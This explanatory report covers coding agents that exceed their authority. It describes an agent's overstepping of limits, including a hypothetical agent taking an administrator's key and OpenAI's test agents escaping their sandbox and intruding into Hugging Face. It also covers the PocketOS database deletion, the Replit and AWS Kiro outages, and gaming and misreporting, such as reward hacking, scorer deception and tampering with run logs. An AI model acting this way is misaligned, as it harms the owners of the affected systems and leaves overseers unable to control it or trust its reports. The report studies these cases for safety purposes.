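# Coding agents that exceed their authority and cause damage, weighed against their security benefits

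## How coding agents work and when their behaviour counts as misaligned

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, writing code and executing commands. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to repair bugs, run tests, update servers, and find and fix vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let someone do what the software's owner did not permit. The agents work on real machines with real passwords, and some of their work has gone badly wrong. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that an agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. Three months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Engineers disagree about what such cases show, partly because the companies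 that build these agents do not all mean the same thing by "misaligned".

### The loop, the harness and the sandbox

On its own, a model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, gives it instructions, tools and permissions, and runs the commands it generates. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. After a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of commands, until the model produces a message for the user, which may be a report that the work is finished or a question.

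A coding agent reads, plans, acts, observes the result and repeats the cycle. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The user doesn't have to specify these steps in advance, which makes the agent useful but also means the user cannot foresee everything it will do.

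A coding agent can lose its user's instructions during a long task. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of a session grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in the session can disappear when this happens. OpenAI, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), found a related weakness in its models, which were worse at remembering instructions over long runs until the company trained them to do better. A user who forbids something at the start therefore cannot assume that the prohibition still has any effect hours later.

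Many harnesses confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. The sandbox can leave some tools uncovered. In Codex, according to Bolin, it covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. The harness also sends the model a written description of the sandbox, with instructions on when to ask for permission. These instructions limit the agent only if the model follows them, whereas a blocked network connection stops the agent whatever the model produces, unless the block has a flaw.

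An agent generally inherits its user's credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove the holder may act on a system. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, and a remote server cannot distinguish a valid key sent by an agent from one sent by a person. If the user's account can delete a customer database, so can the agent. Anthropic provides an undo function that saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, but this does not cover databases, deployments and other remote systems.

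The harness can also pause and ask the user to approve a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic grants that most of those commands were probably harmless, but suspects that many people approve them by reflex. That suspicion suits the company's interests, since auto mode replaces most of these requests with a review by a second model. Still, an approval given without thought is poor evidence that the user wanted the action, and it makes it harder to establish afterwards what the agent had authority to do.

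### Four responses to a refused credential

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells an agent to repair a test deployment, a copy of a web application where her team tries out changes before customers see them. The agent reads the error log, finds a wrong setting, corrects it and runs the command to put the corrected version on the test server. The server rejects the agent's credential, and the agent can't tell from the error message whether the credential expired or someone withdrew it on purpose.

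The agent can stop and tell the developer that it has corrected the setting, that the server refused the credential and that the test site is still down. This delays the work, and the delay may be long if she has gone home for the night.

Alternatively, the agent can ask her whether she will renew the credential or wants it to use a different one. Her answer can change what the agent is entitled to do. If she tells it to use a second key, and she has the authority to share that key, then using it is part of the task.

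The agent can also look for another route within its authority. For example, if the project's instructions allow deployment through a shared build service and the agent already has permission to use it, trying that service is ordinary competence. An agent that gave up at every error message would be of little use, and this kind of persistence is much of what people pay for.

Finally, the agent can search the machine for other credentials, find an administrator's key that a colleague left in a configuration file for a different job, and use it. The server accepts the key, the test site comes back, and the agent tells the developer that it is working again. Nothing has broken, but the agent has taken an out-of-scope action, one that was technically possible but that its task and permissions did not authorise. If the key had also worked on the production server, which customers use, a wrong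 address in the command would have released unfinished software to them.

The fourth response has occurred in practice. Anthropic describes a session from its internal incident log in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files and system settings for other tokens. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by its model Claude Opus 4.6 during internal use. Neither account gives a rate. Some evidence suggests that the behaviour depends on the model. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer model designed for long tasks often kept trying.

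In practice, the third response can be hard to distinguish from the fourth. If the spare key sits in the project's own folder under the name "deploy-backup", one could argue that whoever put it there meant it for this situation. Anthropic tells its reviewing model that the user's request sets what the agent may do, and that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, apart from a short list of routine exceptions. In most of the cases where the reviewing model still wrongly allowed a dangerous action, it had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewing model took this to cover overwriting the project's history.

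### Four causes of damage

An agent can cause the same harm for different reasons. Suppose the agent has emptied the database behind our developer's application.

One possibility is that the agent was wrong about what a command would do. It ran a reset command thinking it would clear the test database, but the settings pointed to the production database. Anthropic calls these honest mistakes and gives the example of an agent that wrongly assumes a shared resource is used only for testing.

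A second possibility is that the agent could tell the database was not part of its job, but removed old records because they were blocking the repair. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" and observes that it is hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to detect. It looks like sensible problem-solving that has gone beyond what the user authorised.

The instruction may also have come from an outsider. Agents read web pages, files and error logs, and an attacker can plant text in any of these that tells the agent to delete data or send out its credentials. This is usually called prompt injection. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison distinguishes it from accidental damage and says it worries him more.

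Or a person may have deliberately used the agent to do harm, in which case the agent did what its user wanted and the user is at fault. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion (August 2026), OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of cooperating agents for this purpose.

The subject here is the second cause, and also the first where the two are hard to tell apart. They often are, because they differ in what the agent believed, and the record of its commands may not show that. In one session that OpenAI describes, a model faced a large number of stuck processes and issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The model may have misjudged how far the command reached, or it may have treated the loss of the other processes as acceptable. In a similar case from Anthropic, a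 user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (disused lines of development in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic classifies this as escalation of scope, but the same facts would also fit a misreading of the request.

### Misalignment without malice

In this report, an agent is misaligned when what it pursues differs from what its principals authorised. The principals are the people and organisations on whose behalf the agent acts, such as the user who set the task and the employer who owns the systems. An agent can be misaligned without malice or a hidden goal. In the invented case, the agent was trying to get the test site working, as the developer wanted, but it pursued that goal by any available means, and she had authorised only some of them. A purely factual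 mistake does not count as misalignment, because the agent is still pursuing what it was supposed to pursue.

Others define misalignment differently. In its March 2026 account, Anthropic calls an agent "misaligned" only if it pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. It lists overeager behaviour as a separate cause of dangerous actions. OpenAI uses the word more broadly. It calls its agents' conduct in the Hugging Face intrusion misaligned, while explaining that they were trying to solve the tests it had set them. Anthropic does not use the word consistently. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety-testing report released with the model in February 2026, it measures "misaligned behavior" as a broad category that includes both unwanted actions the model takes on its own initiative and cooperation with human misuse.

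The wider sense of "misaligned" suits the subject better, since the damage to a database is the same whether or not the agent had plans of its own. But readers who associate misalignment with scheming machines may take the word to imply more than the evidence supports. When Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of Opus 4.6 during training, it found no sign of unexpected coherent goals and no clear case of a deceptive or highly surprising action that was not roughly aimed at the task. The model was still changing at the time, and the review does not prove that such goals or actions were absent. Still, the findings are consistent with an agent that goes too far in doing what someone asked.

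### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

One possible explanation for this behaviour is how developers train the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often an automatic program, and it checks only what its designers thought to check.

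Suppose the repair of the test deployment were a training task, with a grader that gives one point if the site works at the end and zero otherwise. An agent that stops and reports scores zero, and so does one that asks when nobody in the training environment can answer. An agent that uses the permitted build service scores one point, as does one that borrows the administrator's key. If the build service is removed, this becomes an impossible task, meaning one that nobody can complete in the intended way, and only borrowing the key scores a point. Training on enough tasks like this makes an agent more likely to borrow the key and less likely to report honestly, unless the designers penalise borrowing the key or reward honest reports. Whether real training has had this effect is an empirical question that this invented example cannot settle.

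Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. It overlaps with misalignment as defined above, but either can occur without the other. A program may exploit a badly designed scoring rule while staying within its authority, and an agent working for a customer may exceed its authority when nobody is scoring its work. OpenAI points out that finding hidden shortcuts can be exactly what people want from an intelligent agent, which makes it difficult to separate wanted from unwanted shortcuts in training.

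The problem is older than coding agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average.

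DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later used the same boat to explain how rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best. Designers often add these rewards because learning is slow when only the final outcome is rewarded. They don't change the best strategy if they are "potential-based", which roughly means that an agent gains reward for making progress and loses the same amount when that progress is lost. Going round in a circle then adds no reward overall, whereas the boat gained reward from its targets on every lap.

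A case from 2024 looks much more like the present ones. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (September 2024) reports a hacking exercise for o1-preview, then its new reasoning model. The model was supposed to break into a program running in a container, a sealed-off compartment of a computer, and read a hidden piece of text called a flag. The container never started because of a bug in the test equipment. When the model could not connect, it scanned the network for a possible fault. It found that a configuration error had given it access to the control interface for all the containers on the host machine. It used the interface to locate the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag, and read the flag from the log.

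OpenAI judged this benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. The test equipment did not rely on the open interface for its security, and the model version involved had not received the additional safety training that OpenAI gives models before release. But OpenAI also saw key elements of power seeking in the episode, because when the model's goal proved impossible, it gathered more resources and reached the goal in an unexpected way.

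Both descriptions seem right. Nobody had forbidden the model to touch the host machine or authorised it to use the machine freely, so the episode falls somewhere between the third and fourth responses to the refused credential. The model did not need expert hacking skills to do this. OpenAI rated o1-preview's cybersecurity risk as low, and in the same set of exercises the model, after safety training, solved 2.5% of the professional-level challenges and none of the college-level ones.

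## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in another of OpenAI's hacking tests met impossible tasks and looked for a way around them, as in the o1-preview exercise. This time, hundreds of agents worked together and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed the events from logs, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI models, read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI's offices.

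### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, so the agent doesn't have to find the flaw, as Willison points out. It has to write a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. It proves success by retrieving a flag, as in the o1-preview exercise. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the METR and Redwood researchers, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The o1-preview model had no such explicit limit. However, some ExploitGym tasks were impossible to complete using only the specified vulnerability.

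OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. Each had its own sandbox and fetched software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, so that it never had to contact a public website. But all the agents shared that server, which did not hide one agent's activity from another.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models. The research model was about the same size as Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Wijk and colleagues understood that nobody had built it to misbehave for an experiment.

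Both models ran without OpenAI's production safeguards. In the company's later tests, those safeguards greatly reduced this kind of behaviour. The agents had no filters to block dangerous hacking, none of the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, and no second model reviewing risky commands. OpenAI leaves the filters off in such tests to measure the most a model can do. Only the sandbox and network controls were left to contain the agents.

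### The warnings OpenAI missed

The trouble had started in May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on the package server. By May 26, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. OpenAI later found that an internal team had noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. The responders traced the scanning to the test and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

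It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the server late on July 4 and made it unavailable. On July 5, responders found a user account that the agents had created for themselves, along with other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which develops Artifactory, and switched to a clean copy of the server, which erased the old messages. The tests resumed on July 7.

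OpenAI had repaired the specific flaws, but the agents still shared a server and had tasks they could not solve. The company's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. This suggests a failure of communication, because the responders had identified the board on June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

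### From the message board to Hugging Face

By July 8, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw in the server. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the server to ask other agents for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have come across the messages.

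The agents divided up the work. One with an unusually large computing budget took over the first agent's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. It had other agents persuade those that had nearly used up their budgets to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some results that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone. They also saw duplicated work and conflicts over shared tools, and were unsure how much the coordination helped the agents reach their goal.

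On July 9, agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. The next day an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Early on July 11 the same agent found how to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files.

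Once another agent had repeated this and posted the method on the board, hundreds of agents stopped their own work and joined in. Wijk and colleagues put the total at about 700. They also found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began soon took part, although agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. By the afternoon of July 11, agents were running their own commands on machines that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers, and within another 13 hours they had administrative access to several groups of machines.

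At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so nobody there can have stopped the agents in response to it. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

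Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, including the preparations outside its network. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on July 11, nearly twice as many as on any other day. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, but there were so many that the intrusion succeeded despite the low success rate.

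### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that Hugging Face uses to process datasets and gained full control of at least one of the underlying servers. They obtained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines managed together, and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. On July 13 the agents used a stolen key to modify a private code repository and propose a change to the company's software, but the proposal was closed before it could reach any released product.

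The intrusion harmed customers less than this degree of access would have allowed. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or with CyberGym, a similar test. They also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages that were affected. Network restrictions kept the agents out of the main production database, and the five datasets were in a separate internal one. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* points out that this corrects OpenAI's first account, in which the agents broke into Hugging Face's production database.

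These findings depend on the logs that survived. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of bulk copying in the logs Hugging Face reviewed does not prove that nothing left its systems. Some private material did leave, because the agents put an encrypted copy of a private CyberGym archive in a public dataset and left secrets from Hugging Face's production systems in public locations for other agents to collect.

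Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said that whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This is good evidence that the agents were not trying to damage Hugging Face, though a careful human thief might do the same to avoid being noticed. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and Schneier asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main law against hacking.

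Besides Hugging Face and the Modal customer's application, the intrusion affected someone else's account on a storage service that OpenAI does not name. The agents used the account to hold files and stolen credentials. In a separate series of events that ended on July 19, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and may have exposed some of it to the internet.

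### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security software, which uses a language model to sort serious warnings from routine ones, flagged the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used AI agents to analyse the log of the attacker's actions, which it estimates took hours instead of the usual days. The attack had spread over a weekend, which may well have slowed the company's response. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

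Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. OpenAI had switched off this kind of filter for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. It says this is no argument against safety filters, but advises other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before they need it.

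When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it could say only that an autonomous agent system was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved through an alarm about activity inside its own network. While investigating further on July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' involvement on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

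### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at the company over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back and gave them more data. They eventually had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

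METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected their decisions while drafting, but they stand by their findings.

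The agreement with OpenAI limited the work to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The researchers did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how far the damage extended or whether OpenAI had responded well. The agreement also did not cover whether the case was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The account of the missed warnings in June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has the most reason to present them favourably.

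A further weakness is that AI agents did much of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and three people could not have read them in six days. The researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these analyst agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but doubt that they would have noticed. The agents in the attack had also tried to alter the records of their own runs, with some small-scale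 success.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from the board, so the researchers could check it fairly directly. Claims about what the agents were thinking depend much more on which passages the AI analysts picked and how they summarised them.

### The dispute over motive

Investigators agree that the agents wanted to pass the test, but disagree about what they hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by looking for the solutions online. Hugging Face also concluded, from the logs, that they meant to steal the answers instead of solving the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

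Their reason is that the agents could already generate the correct flag for any task in the test, having worked out how within hours of setting up the board. The agents did not use this method because, after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check the record of each attempt and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. Many were sure that their own tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. They still needed a way to make a forbidden route look like the permitted one, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer made its decision.

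One of the leading agents thought that Hugging Face's machines might be hosting the programs the agents had to attack. If so, the group could replace those programs with easier versions it had already built. The agents sent to check found no sign of this.

The stolen files do not show whether the agents wanted the answers or clues about the marking. The datasets appear to contain test problems and solutions, which agents would have had reason to open in either case. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems better supported than Hugging Face's, even allowing for the unreliable AI analysts. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, whereas Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning. Their explanation also accounts for why agents that could already produce the flags went on to attack another company, which Hugging Face's does not. Still, the 700 agents may have had different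 motives, and some had been asking for material related to the tests since July 8.

The disagreement affects which precautions would work. If the agents were after the answers, a developer could remove much of the incentive by keeping solutions off the internet. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, hiding the solutions would not have been enough, because they might have targeted any system that could reveal how the test was scored.

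The agents were also wrong about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never turned on a check of how an agent obtained its flag. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out before the attack on Hugging Face began.

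## The case that the damage comes from excessive access

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox before they could reach Hugging Face. The agents in the cases below faced far fewer barriers. They deleted databases, files and a running service on systems that accepted their commands. Many engineers and security specialists blame the damage on the access these agents had. They consider an agent with broad credentials a privileged user, much like a system administrator, and say someone gave these agents more privilege than their tasks required.

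### The agent as a privileged user

Security teams have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs, so that an error or a stolen password does limited harm. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, applies the rule to agents. IANS tells companies to list all their agents, decide the most destructive thing each may do without human approval, and enforce that limit in the infrastructure instead of in written policy. Each agent should have its own short-lived credentials, which it never shares with a person.

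One advantage of limiting an agent's access is that it works even when the cause of a harmful action is unknown. A credential that cannot delete the database protects it whether the agent made a mistake, overstepped its task or followed an attacker's instruction.

People who take this view disagree about who gave agents too much access. Amazon blamed the access settings of one of its own engineers. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed the companies that had sold him a coding tool and a hosting service. He also accused the whole industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe.

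### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He described the software he wanted in ordinary language and left the agent to write it, a practice called "vibe coding". After nine days the agent deleted the project's production database, which by SaaStr's count held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

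Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without his approval. SaaStr says he warned it eleven times in capital letters. But Lemkin had not realised that the project used a single database for both testing and live records. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the live data. It then reported that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data himself and was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or lacked information about what was possible.

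Replit could not enforce the freeze, so it existed only as text in a conversation. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, which he said would "prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it touch their code.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a table, and Replit applies those structural changes to the production database when the user publishes the app. The word "categorically" was too strong, because although an agent can no longer wipe live records on its own, a user who publishes without checking the agent's work could still lose a table.

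### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people told the Financial Times. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the service for 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers did not need that approval.

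Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in a single region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

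Amazon is probably right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage. But that is no evidence for its other claim, that AI was not a cause. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, since a person could have made the same error by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made it but didn't. Docker argues that a senior engineer with the same permissions would have talked to a colleague before tearing down a live service over a small bug. This seems plausible, but Docker sells sandboxes for agents, and its step-by-step reconstruction quotes the engineer's request to Kiro without giving a source. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

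The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool called Q Developer. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that some incident did occur.

Without seeing the engineer's request, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether Kiro exceeded its authority. Someone may have told it to fix the fault by any means and switched off its requests for approval. The outage is therefore weak evidence of misalignment, and it fits well with the view that the damage comes from excessive access.

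### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, process payments and track vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On April 24, 2026, an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the popular coding tool Cursor, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

The agent came across a credential that did not match. By Crane's account, it decided on its own initiative to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but unknown to him, it also allowed its holder to delete production storage. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. Railway asked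 for no confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Its backups were apparently deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

This was the fourth response to a refused credential in our hypothetical case, but here it led to the damage that the developer in that case avoided. The agent also misjudged what the deletion would affect. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed only staging would be affected, though it is unclear how much such explanations are worth as evidence. Even if the guess had been right, the agent would still have used a key meant for another purpose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete.

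Crane directs most of his anger at the two vendors. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and the day before the deletion Railway was promoting a new way for agents to connect to its service. He complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token effectively gives full access.

Railway disputes part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that PocketOS's token covered the entire account, although narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or one environment within it. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest one. But the narrower tokens he describes restrict only where the holder can act, not what it can do there. A token for managing domains in the production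 environment might still have been able to delete production storage, so part of Crane's complaint still holds.

Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that someone deleted through its website, but a delete command sent through its API took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command while trying to repair a database that would not start. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The customer describes the deletion as their own and mentions no agent. If that is the whole story, a person lost a volume in the same way, which is strong evidence that the API's immediate deletion was a large part of the problem. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API only after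 the PocketOS case.

### What PocketOS recovered

Crane published his account on Saturday, April 25, when his newest usable backup was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental firms to pick up cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data more than 30 hours after the deletion.

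Railway had restored the data by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper confirmed the figure, counting from when he and Crane connected. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He says PocketOS has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware also describes the recovery as apparently complete.

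Other accounts still report a permanent loss. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS lost everything since its three-month-old backup, and Techzine writes that it could not fully recover data from recent months. IANS reported on May 4 that restoring the old backup took more than three days and left significant gaps. None of them mentions that Railway had recovered newer data, and much of what they describe matches Crane's first post. Crane had called in lawyers and publicly attacked Railway, so he had little reason to exaggerate the recovery for Railway's benefit. PocketOS most likely got its data back, after about two days of disruption and much manual work.

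It may also have been lucky. Railway's employee had told the earlier customer that such a deletion was permanent, whereas Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. It is unclear whether a customer without that audience would have received the same help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked Railway for the same rescue after erasing data with a command inside the database. The customer was told that the two situations were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the storage volume itself and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of event. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advises customers to export separate copies.

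### Two cases closer to plain error

In two later cases the agent seems to have misunderstood what its command would do. Both rest on posts by anonymous developers on Reddit.

The first happened on July 28, 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without asking. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database changes. To plan a change, Prisma rebuilds the database's structure in a disposable "shadow" database and compares the result with the real one. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

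Prisma explains that it wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking, because a shadow database is meant to be wiped. It warns users never to enter the same address for the shadow database and the main one. In this case the wipe emptied all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because Prisma rebuilt the structure from old files that did not include them. The agent noticed within minutes, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

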